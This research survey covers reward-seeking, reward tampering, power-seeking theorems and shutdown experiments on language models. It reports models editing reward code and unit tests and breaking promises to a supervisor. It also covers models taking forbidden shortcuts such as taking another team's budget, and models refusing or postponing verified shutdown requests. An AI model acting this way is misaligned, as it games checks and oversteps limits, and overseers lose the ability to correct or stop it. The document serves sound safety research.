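Everitt and colleagues define a reinforcement learning agent as one that optimizes its reward signal. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that policy gradient training doesn't normally produce such an agent. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward, whether or not it represents reward internally.

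Suppose somebody trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press makes the robot's preceding decisions more likely in similar situations, and those decisions were about trash. If the robot later works out what the button does, Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because training has never reinforced a decision made for the button's sake. If the robot cares about trash, it has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of collecting trash.

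Early exploration could undermine this argument, because if the robot hits the button by accident, the update reinforces hitting it. Turner advises keeping the button away from the robot until the robot can predict the effect of hitting it. So the argument depends on what a policy tries and in what order, which varies between training runs.

Turner later added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE. The limit matters because value-based learners use estimates of reward to choose actions. In the three-cell corridor, the Q-learning agent goes right because its table predicts a discounted reward of 0.9. If it found a button worth 100 and kept exploring, that value would spread back through the table until the agent headed for the button from every cell. A planner with a learned model of its rewards could head for the button without ever having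 pressed it, if its model predicted the reward correctly. Turner agrees that AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, would seize control of its reward, but doubts that real training approaches AIXI. Turner expects the essay's main lessons to extend to some model-based systems, but accepts that the method will affect which values develop.

The standard reply is that training selects for high reward, however the policy achieves it. Turner answers that training selects equally for whatever accompanies reward. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success and produced people who want many other things. Turner's answer is strongest when reward and the thing that accompanies it always occur together. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal that is also the only red object in the room, training selects for reaching red objects as much as for getting reward. But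 if the goal changes colour between rooms, a policy that pursues red objects earns less reward than one that finds out what the grader rewards.

Language models that cheat on programming tests, for instance by hardcoding the expected answers instead of writing a working program, seem to contradict Turner. Turner has since replied that this is nearly always gaming, meaning that the model has found an unintended way to pass, which doesn't show that it values the reward signal. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, makes a similar distinction between reward-hacking, which means taking unintended actions that earn high reward, and reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what would earn high reward and acting on it. A simulated boat that drives in circles to collect points is reward-hacking, even though it has no concept of reward. A model is reward-seeking but not reward-hacking if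 it could hardcode the answers but refrains because it expects a grader to notice.

Turner has withdrawn one argument from 2022, that a system couldn't learn to pursue reward early in training because it wouldn't yet know about reward. Language models have already read about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can reinforce thoughts about it. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than in 2022 but still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously. A model would refute this prediction if, after ordinary reinforcement learning, it chose reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time in varied settings and tried to influence the reward signal itself.

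### Evidence from language models

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an early direct test of tampering, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained an Anthropic language model on a curriculum of tasks it could cheat on in increasingly serious ways, starting with flattery and ending with altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it access to the code that computed its reward, which it had never seen in training. The model edited the code in well under 1% of roughly 33,000 trials, while a model that hadn't been through the curriculum never did so in 100,000. Training the model not to cheat on the early tasks reduced the tampering but didn't eliminate it. Turner counts the low rate as support for the 2022 prediction, but the curriculum did produce tampering in a situation where training had never rewarded it.

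Behaviour alone seldom shows whether a model seeks reward, because a reward-seeking model acts the same as one that does what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards what they intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two kinds of model by changing what a model believes about its grader. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about the grader's preferences.

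To change a belief, Højmark and colleagues train the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks, written as if the belief were true. The documents describe what people or graders prefer but never show a model acting on those preferences, so the model can't copy the behaviour from them. The researchers avoid stating the preference in the prompt because a model may disbelieve it or recognize that it is being tested. One model reasoned that it should follow the users' preference because that was what graders would reward.

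They train two copies of each model. The first learns that the grader prefers one style of code, such as list comprehensions, while users prefer for-loops. The second learns the opposite. The measure is the difference in how often the copies use comprehensions:

gap = rate(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − rate(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

A positive gap means that the model favors the grader's preference. The second preference is essential because, in earlier trials with only one, models inferred that users probably liked whatever the grader liked, so a change in style didn't show whether the model was aiming to satisfy the grader or the users.

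Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified all three. The model trained to please the grader showed a gap of 81 percentage points when its documents set the grader against users. On three other sets of tasks, the method still identified the models trained to please the grader and OpenAI's leadership, but the one trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on average. Højmark and colleagues attribute this mostly to weak training of that model.

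They then measured four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that trained only capabilities, not safety. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. When the documents set two of those three against each other, the gaps changed comparatively little. The increase therefore seems specific to the grader, although it was weak or uncertain on some tasks.

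A second experiment tested honesty instead of code style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Gap in percentage points |
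|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as in the 87% condition. After reading documents that convinced it the grader rewarded honesty, it was mostly honest, even though the same documents stated that its developers preferred task completion. A test with falsified reports gave a similar result. The late checkpoint's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, at least in these tasks.

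Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, supplied two models that had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the unit-test files. This is tampering by Everitt and colleagues' definition, since the tests compute the reward. On one feature of code style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for OpenAI's original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that edited tests. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the training seems to have taught the models more than just editing tests.

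There is also some evidence from models' internal representations. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, which found that the model represented environments differently when they were easier to cheat in. Steering the model away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. An internal monitor for Claude Opus 4.8 detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

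These results make it hard to argue that reward only shapes a network and never figures in its decisions, but they don't meet Turner's criterion. A model that breaks a promise to finish a graded task has not chosen reward over the task, and Højmark and colleagues don't distinguish between a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that wants it for some other purpose. The models that edited unit tests come closer to meeting the criterion, but only on coding tasks. The method also doesn't test whether a model would change its grader if it could. A model might evaluate plans using its beliefs about its current grader, as a current-RF agent does with its current reward function, or it might value a high score from whatever grader it ends up with.

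The o3 evidence comes from a single training run, and the tasks were mostly short. vigji's unsuccessful replication compared Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret, because their method needed extensive tuning to give reliable results. The replication may have failed because Olmo's training did not produce reward-seeking, or because the documents did not change its beliefs enough. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that language models in controlled tests learned shortcuts such as altering an exposed score field. In some cases, the models' ordinary performance scores stayed level or improved while the shortcut spread, so a developer watching only those scores would have missed it.

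### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

A simple calculation suggests why sensitivity to the grader could grow during training. Suppose that in each of many environments, a policy can earn the same reward through a habit that works only there or by reasoning about what the grader wants, which works everywhere. Each habit starts with a probability of 10%, and reasoning about the grader starts with 0.1%. The policy gradient is proportional to the probability, so one visit to an environment strengthens its habit 100 times as much as it strengthens reasoning about the grader. But every environment strengthens that reasoning, so a first pass through more than 100 environments strengthens it more than it strengthens any single habit, assuming that learning carries over fully between environments.

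*Physics of RL* finds a similar boundary between habits and reward-seeking in its toy model. The boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability of reward-seeking multiplies the required diversity by about the same factor. That factor is ten in the calculation above. Both calculations are simplified. Apollo Research proposes using its method for measuring training pressures to test such arguments quantitatively, and its researchers and their co-authors have checked the method on several models and training pipelines.

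In 2022, Turner allowed that a broad curriculum might reinforce thoughts about reward across many tasks at once, but added that reward is only one motive that could produce the rewarded actions. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also doesn't especially privilege reward-seeking among the motives that training favours. A model might, for instance, seek reward for the whole episode or a high return for each individual action.

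### Guarantees about the training update

Another approach avoids the question of what goals the network has by designing the training update so that tampering receives no reinforcement. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato et al., 2020) replaces ordinary rewards with a supervisor's approval, which is a judgement of how good an action is, including its later consequences. The training program samples two actions independently from the policy. The agent carries out the first and the supervisor judges the second, so the approval is "decoupled" from the action the agent takes.

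Suppose a policy works or tampers with equal probability. The supervisor's true approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to any score the supervisor gives. If the supervisor judges the action taken, working scores 1 and tampering scores 10. The average is 5.5, so the policy gradient changes the preference for working in proportion to 0.5 × (1 − 5.5) = −2.25, and training reinforces tampering. With decoupled approval there are four equally likely cases:

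| Action taken | Action judged | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 11 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 10 |

Working now scores 6 on average when the supervisor judges it, and tampering scores 5. The preference for working changes in proportion to 0.5 × (6 − 5.5) = 0.25, as it would without corruption. The corruption still adds noise, so training needs more samples, but it doesn't bias training toward either action.

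The general argument takes one line. Let a be the action taken and q the action judged. If the score is H(q) + C(a), where H is true approval and C is the corruption, the average update in a given state is

E[∇ log π(q) · H(q)] + E[∇ log π(q)] · E[C(a)]

The expectation in the second term splits into a product because the two actions are independent. The first factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions sum to 1. This holds whether the policy is a neural network or a table. Uesato and colleagues prove that, for a natural class of corruptions, both the individual updates and the policies at convergence favour the intended behaviour.

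Approval matters as much as decoupling. If training summed future scores, it could still reinforce tampering, because tampering would raise all later scores. The update uses only the immediate judgement, so later corrupted scores don't reinforce the action that corrupted them.

The proof fails if the corruption depends on which action the supervisor judges. Suppose that after tampering, the supervisor scores tampering 10 and working 0. The average score is then 0.5 for working and 5 for tampering, so training reinforces tampering again. An agent could therefore gain a lot by persuading its supervisor that tampering is good, although it would gain nothing by shifting every score equally.

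Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in simulated 3D environments where feedback reached the agent through blocks that it could push. Ordinary agents learned to move the blocks to improve their feedback, while those trained with decoupled approval learned the intended task. The networks didn't need to contain a reward function or plan with one.

Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (*MONA*; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses plans that spread a reward hack over several steps. Training reinforces each step only for its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. As in Hudson's transformed reward, later rewards do not reinforce earlier steps, but the forecast of later usefulness comes from an overseer instead of a critic trained on the agent's original goal.

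Suppose a language model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The program passes 60% of the time if the tests are thorough and 95% of the time if they are trivial. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes credit for the final result back to the first step, so it reinforces writing trivial tests. Under MONA, the overseer rates the tests before anybody runs the program. If thorough tests get 0.8 and trivial ones 0.3, training reinforces writing thorough tests. The model still learns to write programs that pass the tests, but it doesn't learn to make the tests easy. In a causal influence diagram, MONA removes the path from the choice of tests through the program to the reward for that choice.

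Farquhar and colleagues tried this task with language models. Ordinary training led to tests that were too easy, and MONA avoided this. In a second task, about loan applications, ordinary training taught the model to pass hidden information from one step to the next, while MONA did not. The third task was a gridworld in which the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera and push in more boxes, but the MONA agent pushed in only one. In all three experiments, the overseer only had to avoid approving the steps that set up the hack, and didn't need to detect the hack itself.

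MONA has no theorem comparable to the one for decoupled approval. It is supported by an argument about incentives and by these experiments. The agent also can't learn a good long-term strategy that the overseer fails to recognize, so it may perform worse than an agent with ordinary training. If the overseer bases approval on how earlier episodes turned out, the removed path can return, because steps that led to a successful hack will look useful. MONA also doesn't prevent a hack that fits within one step. Developers choose what counts as a step for a language model, and if they treat a long answer with thousands of words of reasoning as a single step, training can still reinforce a plan to please the grader within that answer.

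## Theorems that most goals favour keeping options open

Utility indifference, the off-switch game and safe interruptibility are all remedies for an agent's incentive to avoid being switched off. Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) argued informally that certain intermediate aims, such as survival and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal, an idea Bostrom called instrumental convergence. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of this idea into a theorem. The theorem is a warning rather than a remedy, but it relies on similar idealizations.

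### Counting reward functions

Suppose an agent makes a single choice. It can shut down, which leaves it in one state for good, or it can continue, which lets it move to any of k other states and stay there for good. Each state pays its own reward at every step. Nobody knows these rewards, so treat them as independent draws from one continuous distribution. An optimal policy goes to the state with the highest reward. Each of the k + 1 states is equally likely to be that state, so continuing is optimal with probability

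k / (k + 1)

With three alternatives to shutdown, the probability that avoiding shutdown is optimal is 75%, and with 99 it is 99%. The shape of the distribution makes no difference. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a forum post about the theorem, also frames the question as how probable it is that avoiding shutdown is optimal, given some beliefs about the agent's utility function.

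Turner and colleagues don't need independent draws. They take any assignment of rewards to states and consider every way of shuffling the same rewards among the same states. With one shutdown state, two alternatives, and rewards of 5, 2 and 1, there are six arrangements:

| Shutdown | State A | State B | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | Continue |
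| 1 | 5 | 2 | Continue |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | Continue |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | Continue |

Swapping the rewards of shutdown and state A turns each arrangement that favours shutdown into one that favours continuing. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and state B does the same but produces different arrangements, so those that favour continuing outnumber those that favour shutdown by two to one. In the theorem, "most reward functions" means most arrangements in each set formed by rearranging the same rewards among the states.

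Under the general theorem, if the futures open to an agent after one action include a relabelled copy of those open after another, at least as many arrangements of reward favour the action with more options. This holds at any discount factor, but few environments are symmetrical enough for it to apply. Turner and colleagues therefore prove a broader result for agents that maximize their average reward over unlimited time and so ignore anything temporary. For most reward functions, such an agent does not settle in any given state. A robot in a room tends not to settle in the exact centre, though it may pass through. It can't leave shutdown, so to settle anywhere else it has to avoid shutdown entirely. Most reward functions for Pac-Man likewise make it optimal not to die at once, even though few of them resemble the game's own score.

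Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as the reward per step it could get from then on, averaged over possible reward functions:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · average of [ V(s) − R(s) ]

V(s) is the highest total discounted reward available from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being there now, which the agent can no longer affect. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only get that state's reward, which averages 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose between two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

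Power here means the ability to do well at a range of goals, and an agent can gain it without leaving anyone worse off. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking agents disempower anyone.

### What the count says about a particular agent

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent maximizes its own values, not rearrangements of them. If the designer has given shutdown a reward of 5, the agent shuts down, and the four rearrangements that favour continuing don't affect it. They matter only if the designer could easily have produced one by accident, and the theorem doesn't establish how likely that is. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and that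 some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice. But they add that it may be hard to find a reward function that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

The count also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. With one shutdown state and nine alternatives, continuing is optimal for 90% of arrangements. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only does harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 91 states and the same nine alternatives remain, entering Dreamland is optimal for 91% of arrangements. By this reasoning, designers could apparently solve the shutdown problem by telling agents about Dreamland.

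The natural reply is that an agent with goals in the outside world would see little difference between dream states, but might care about differences in the results of continuing to operate. Thorstad sympathizes with this reply but points out that making it means giving up the counting argument. The reply relies on a view of what agents care about, and that view would have to be defended for trained systems.

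### Decision procedures that aren't optimal

In the doctoral dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) predicted from the theorems that most formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI a reason to take over the world, and that such an agent would very probably resist correction.

*Reward is not the optimization target*, which Turner published later that year, casts doubt on applying the theorem directly to trained systems. The theorem describes optimal policies for a given reward function, but a network trained on that function may neither follow such a policy nor value the reward. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) cites Turner's essay to explain why the original theorem isn't enough to predict what a trained agent will do.

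Turner and Prasad Tadepalli (2022) had already proved a version that does not require optimality. Their theorem covers any decision procedure whose choices can be redirected by changing a parameter, such as a list of rewards. In Krakovna and Kramar's restatement, the theorem applies if every arrangement of the parameter that favours shutdown can be shuffled in n different ways into one that favours continuing, and these shuffles never produce the same arrangement twice. Then at least n times as many arrangements favour continuing as favour shutdown.

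A softmax policy meets this condition. If it uses rewards of 5 for shutdown, 2 for state A and 1 for the other alternative as its preferences, it shuts down 94% of the time. Swapping the rewards for shutdown and state A lowers this to 5%. A program that always shuts down on request, whatever its parameter, doesn't meet the condition, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Turner argues that useful training processes are often retargetable in this way, and that the share of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake. Training is plausibly retargetable, since developers can teach the same network very different behaviour by changing the reward. The theorem does not assume exact maximization, but it still gives every arrangement equal weight, whereas developers choose the reward deliberately and test the results.

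### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar bring training into the argument. They assume that an agent learns a goal during training, represented as a reward function that may differ from the one used to train it. The training-compatible goals are the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. Training can't distinguish between these goals, and Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any of them.

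The agent then enters a new situation where it can shut down or continue. It can't return from there to any state it saw in training, and the shutdown state is also new. Rewards in the new states had no effect on behaviour in training, so shuffling them among these states produces goals that fit the training data just as well.

Krakovna and Kramar count the recurrent states, meaning those that the agent can keep returning to, whereas it enters the shutdown state only once. Suppose the agent can reach a recurrent state on its third step and then stay there. With a discount factor of 0.9, its visits are worth

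0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656 + … = 8.1

compared with 1 for the single visit to the shutdown state. Shutdown can then be optimal only if its reward is at least 8.1 times as large, and exchanging the two rewards makes continuing optimal. If n recurrent states have visits worth more than 1, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90%. With a discount factor of 0.5, the visits in the example are worth only 0.5, so that state wouldn't count.

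The proof also requires a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that are never negative. If every state had a reward of −1, the agent would receive −1 only once by shutting down but at every step by continuing, so it would shut down. The result also doesn't cover an agent whose developers included shutdown in its training. Krakovna and Kramar list these assumptions and ask for work on relaxing them.

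In the paper on the shutdown problem, Thorstad disputes the assumption that all goals compatible with training are equally likely. Suppose you come across an unattended albino snake for the first time. You could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to scare children. If your experience left all goals for this situation equally likely, you would have at most an even chance of walking away, and each further option would lower that chance. But people who have learned not to steal apply that lesson to new kinds of property. Thorstad argues that current AI systems also learn general features of situations, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

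The disagreement arises because tables and networks treat unvisited states differently. In a table, an unvisited state's entry can take any value, so every shuffle of those entries fits the training data equally well. A network shares parameters across states, so what it learns about familiar states also changes its estimates for unvisited ones. Some combinations of rewards are then much easier to learn than others, which can reverse the conclusion that most goals favour keeping options open. For example, if shutdown and nine alternatives are equally likely to be optimal, shutdown is optimal for 10% of goals. If training makes a goal that favours shutdown 81 times as likely as one that favours any particular alternative, the probability that shutdown is optimal rises to 81/90, or 90%.

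The best reply to Thorstad's objection is that networks can also generalize in the wrong direction. A request to stop halfway through a task resembles both the instructions a model has learned to follow and the obstacles it has learned to overcome. Training that heavily rewards finishing tasks could make the model more likely to treat the request as an obstacle. Researchers have also found networks that learned unintended goals consistent with their training. The objection therefore shows that n/(n + 1) is the wrong number, but not that the right number is low. Thorstad accepts that training may include too few shutdown requests and supports adding more.

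### Power without a Markov decision process

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to keep the correct part of the idea without relying on MDPs. The agent makes choices in a finite decision tree and maximizes the expected value of a randomly generated utility function over final outcomes. No outcome is more likely than another to receive a high utility, and no utility function is ruled out in advance. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about.

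If one position offers every distribution that another offers and more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. Tarsney applies this to survival. A destroyed agent has only the distribution that follows from its doing nothing, and an agent that survives can usually get the same distribution by choosing to do nothing. If a position extends the range of distributions in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, an agent with any preferences at all will almost certainly choose it. Such an agent will also accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach that position, which is part of Tarsney's answer to the complaint that these results are true by definition.

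Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others. One might then compare the number of options regardless of which outcomes they lead to, as Turner and colleagues do, but Tarsney shows that this comparison can fail to favour the larger set. Suppose an agent can go up, which gives it one lottery, or go down, which lets it choose between two:

| Choice | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
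|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Going down offers a relabelled copy of the lottery available by going up, plus one extra lottery. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, and an agent with the opposite preference goes down, so a random agent is equally likely to do either. The extra lottery doesn't change this because it appeals only to agents that would have gone down anyway.

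Tarsney also proves that no convergent instrumental goal can rank every pair of options, so we often can't predict what agents will choose from knowing that they tend to seek power. This tendency is more useful for predicting the choices of an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome is better than nearly any alternative.

The random utility function represents our ignorance of the agent's goals, but one can object that developers know more about those goals than this assumes. Thorstad would find money useful for many purposes but values other people's welfare and the rule of law too much to rob a bank. Similarly, an AI system trained to respect instructions may have values that outweigh the usefulness of power. Tarsney can reply that the results concern only a default tendency, which developers would still have to remove before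 deployment, but says it is unclear how hard this will be. Tarsney also assumes that agents maximize expected utility, despite doubting the usual argument that optimization produces such agents.

Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable*, without using random goals, that the possibility of a human override lowers the expected success of any agent that treats its goal as settled and needs time to achieve it. Clark concedes that the argument gives the direction of an incentive but not its size, so it doesn't predict what an agent will do.

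### Shutdown experiments on language models

If language models had a general drive to keep running, we would expect them to resist shutdown even when the instruction to stop is clear, and to resist more strongly when they have more to lose. In Schlatter and colleagues' (2026) experiment with maths problems, an instruction to comply removed nearly all the resistance in o3 and GPT-5 but not in Grok 4. According to Thorstad, telling Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if this interrupted its task lowered its rate of resistance only from 72% to 67%.

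The original prompt asked the models to complete the problems and warned them of a shutdown, without explaining which mattered more. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, tested whether this ambiguity caused the models to resist shutdown. Explaining either how to comply or why the shutdown was happening eliminated the resistance. Thorstad reports that they explained the shutdown by telling the model it would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model that wanted to survive would have had more reason to resist after hearing this. The result is strong evidence that unclear instructions caused the resistance, though the experiment covered only one task.

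*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office-style computing tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running when its budget was about to run out. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that the prompts never suggested, such as taking another team's budget without approval. Some shortcuts involved acquiring resources, and others interfered with shutdown or maintenance controls. Models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 trials (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none.

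The researchers changed one condition at a time, with 210 trials for each:

| Condition | Trials in which the model took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden | 1.9% |
| Shortcut forbidden, success described as critical | 1.9% |
| Rules about the shortcut vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 17.6% |

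Models took the shortcut much more often when it helped with the task, as expected if they chose it as a means to an end. Vague rules explain only part of the behaviour. Researchers reviewed the recorded trials and confirmed 83 cases in which a model took a shortcut to help with the task. In 69 of these, the model had opened the relevant policy, or a document stating the limits, before it acted. In 74, it had tried the official procedure first.

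However, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that usefulness for an assigned task doesn't show that a behaviour would serve most final goals, and they found no sign of coherent planning against users. When they repeated the blocked condition with the two Gemini models on the three tasks with the most shortcuts, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 trials. Reminding the models of the policy cut this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report that the official procedure was blocked.

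*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, inserts a shutdown request into a recording of an agent at work and tests how a model responds. The recordings come from two sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from real developers' sessions with coding agents (SWE-chat). Models could use a digital signature to check whether the request came from an authorized operator. Across 63,000 tests of seven models, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

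Biyani and colleagues also sent the same requests as plain text, with no named operator and no way to check the source. In a further test, they hid a shutdown request in a file or query result that the model read during its work. A model that stops in this case has made a mistake, because anyone could have put the text there. The results for Terminal-Bench were:

| Model | Failed to comply, signature check available | Failed to comply, no check | Stopped for a hidden request |
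|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Claude Fable 5 looks like one of the models most resistant to shutdown, but the resistance disappears when a signature check is added. A model that ignores an unsigned request may just be cautious about text from an unknown source, and the two models that most often obeyed the hidden requests had fairly low rates of non-compliance. The signature check came with clear instructions on how to stop, so the comparison doesn't separate doubts about the sender from other uncertainty about what to do.

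Some models confirmed that a request was authorized and still didn't stop. These cases make up 61% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, or slightly under 1% of all tests there. Ambiguity about the sender can't explain them. The models often gave reasons related to the task. Kimi K3, for example, verified a scheduled shutdown but asked to postpone it because it hadn't yet submitted a finished fix. Models sometimes treated a warning that their token budget was nearly exhausted as a reason to work faster, even though the message told them to stop.

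Non-compliance was lowest in all three datasets when the message said the task had been cancelled. This result fits a priority on finishing the task better than a priority on continuing to run. The comparison is imperfect because the cancellation message didn't tell the model to terminate. A model's stated reason may also differ from what caused its behaviour. In almost a fifth of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop but selected the command to postpone.

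These rates are far below what we would expect if training picked goals at random and those that favour continuing outnumbered the rest by n to 1. When models in *ShutdownMod* could check the signature, none failed to comply in more than 12% of tests on any dataset. This supports Thorstad's view that models generalize from the instructions they have seen. It doesn't refute Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, which covers only situations unlike any in training.

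Together, the experiments show that unclear instructions caused much of the resistance, and that some models also put an assigned task ahead of a clear instruction. They provide little evidence of a general drive to survive, but they weren't designed to detect one that came from a goal learned in training. Biyani and colleagues note that their tests cover only goals given in the prompt, and that a model would score as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown. They suggest repeating the tests on models deliberately trained to have misaligned goals. Researchers could also give otherwise identical models different goals, send each the same verified request, and measure how many of those goals lead to resistance. Using the theorems to calculate this requires assuming how likely each goal is.

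## Training agents not to care when they are shut down

If developers could train an agent not to care when it shuts down, whatever its other goals, they wouldn't need to know how likely each goal is. Researchers started with a theorem about one proposal of this kind, then applied the proposal to agents that store their behaviour in a table, to small neural networks and finally to language models.

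### Why complete preferences lead to interference

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proves three theorems about agents with a shutdown button. The theorems suggest that agents meeting some conditions that seem harmless will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, even when they have to sacrifice something to do so.

Suppose again that the chance of a press is 50%, and that the agent can lower it to 10% by blocking the button or raise it to 90% by provoking a press. Let U be the lottery (a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each) that the agent expects to face if nobody presses the button, and P the lottery it expects after a press. The basic theorem is that an agent that prefers U to P will reliably block the button, and one that prefers P to U will reliably provoke a press.

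The proof doesn't require a utility function. It assumes that the agent

- ranks two options the same way whatever else is available;
- has transitive preferences, so that if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z;
- prefers a higher chance of a lottery that it likes better;
- doesn't mind if probability moves between lotteries that it considers equally good;
- plans ahead by predicting its own later choices;
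- cares about the results of interfering with the button, but not about the interference itself.

Such an agent has no reason to interfere if it has no preference between U and P. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, explains why this is rare for an agent with complete preferences. Such an agent lacks a preference only when the two options are exactly tied, and any small change breaks the tie. Utility indifference maintains the tie by recalculating it for every action.

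Thorstad objects that the theorem describes what an agent prefers before anybody has asked it to stop. Thorstad's dog prefers to eat the things it finds on walks, but prefers to drop them when told to. Similarly, an agent that cares about people's wishes may be averse to blocking the button once it is told to shut down, which would violate the last assumption. Thornley argues that training agents to be averse to interfering with the button would be hard. Thorstad replies that agents would need this special training only if they were otherwise willing to defy people and cause a catastrophe, which the theorem doesn't establish.

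Thorstad is right that an agent's values can violate the last assumption. But an agent that obeys every request may still have a reason to stop people from making one, just as a dog that drops things on command may learn to eat them out of sight. A general aversion to resisting shutdown is also hard to specify, because what counts as resisting depends on what people want. Thornley notes that avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resisting, but avoiding it by satisfying the user does not.

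### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley's solution gives up completeness. A trajectory is one possible course of the agent's operation, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. An agent satisfies Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) if it has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories but none between trajectories of different lengths.

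Suppose an agent cares only about making paperclips. It prefers five paperclips in two steps to four in two steps, and a million in three steps to one in three steps. But it has no preference between four in two steps and either of the three-step trajectories. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give both three-step trajectories the same utility as four paperclips in two steps, and therefore the same utility as each other.

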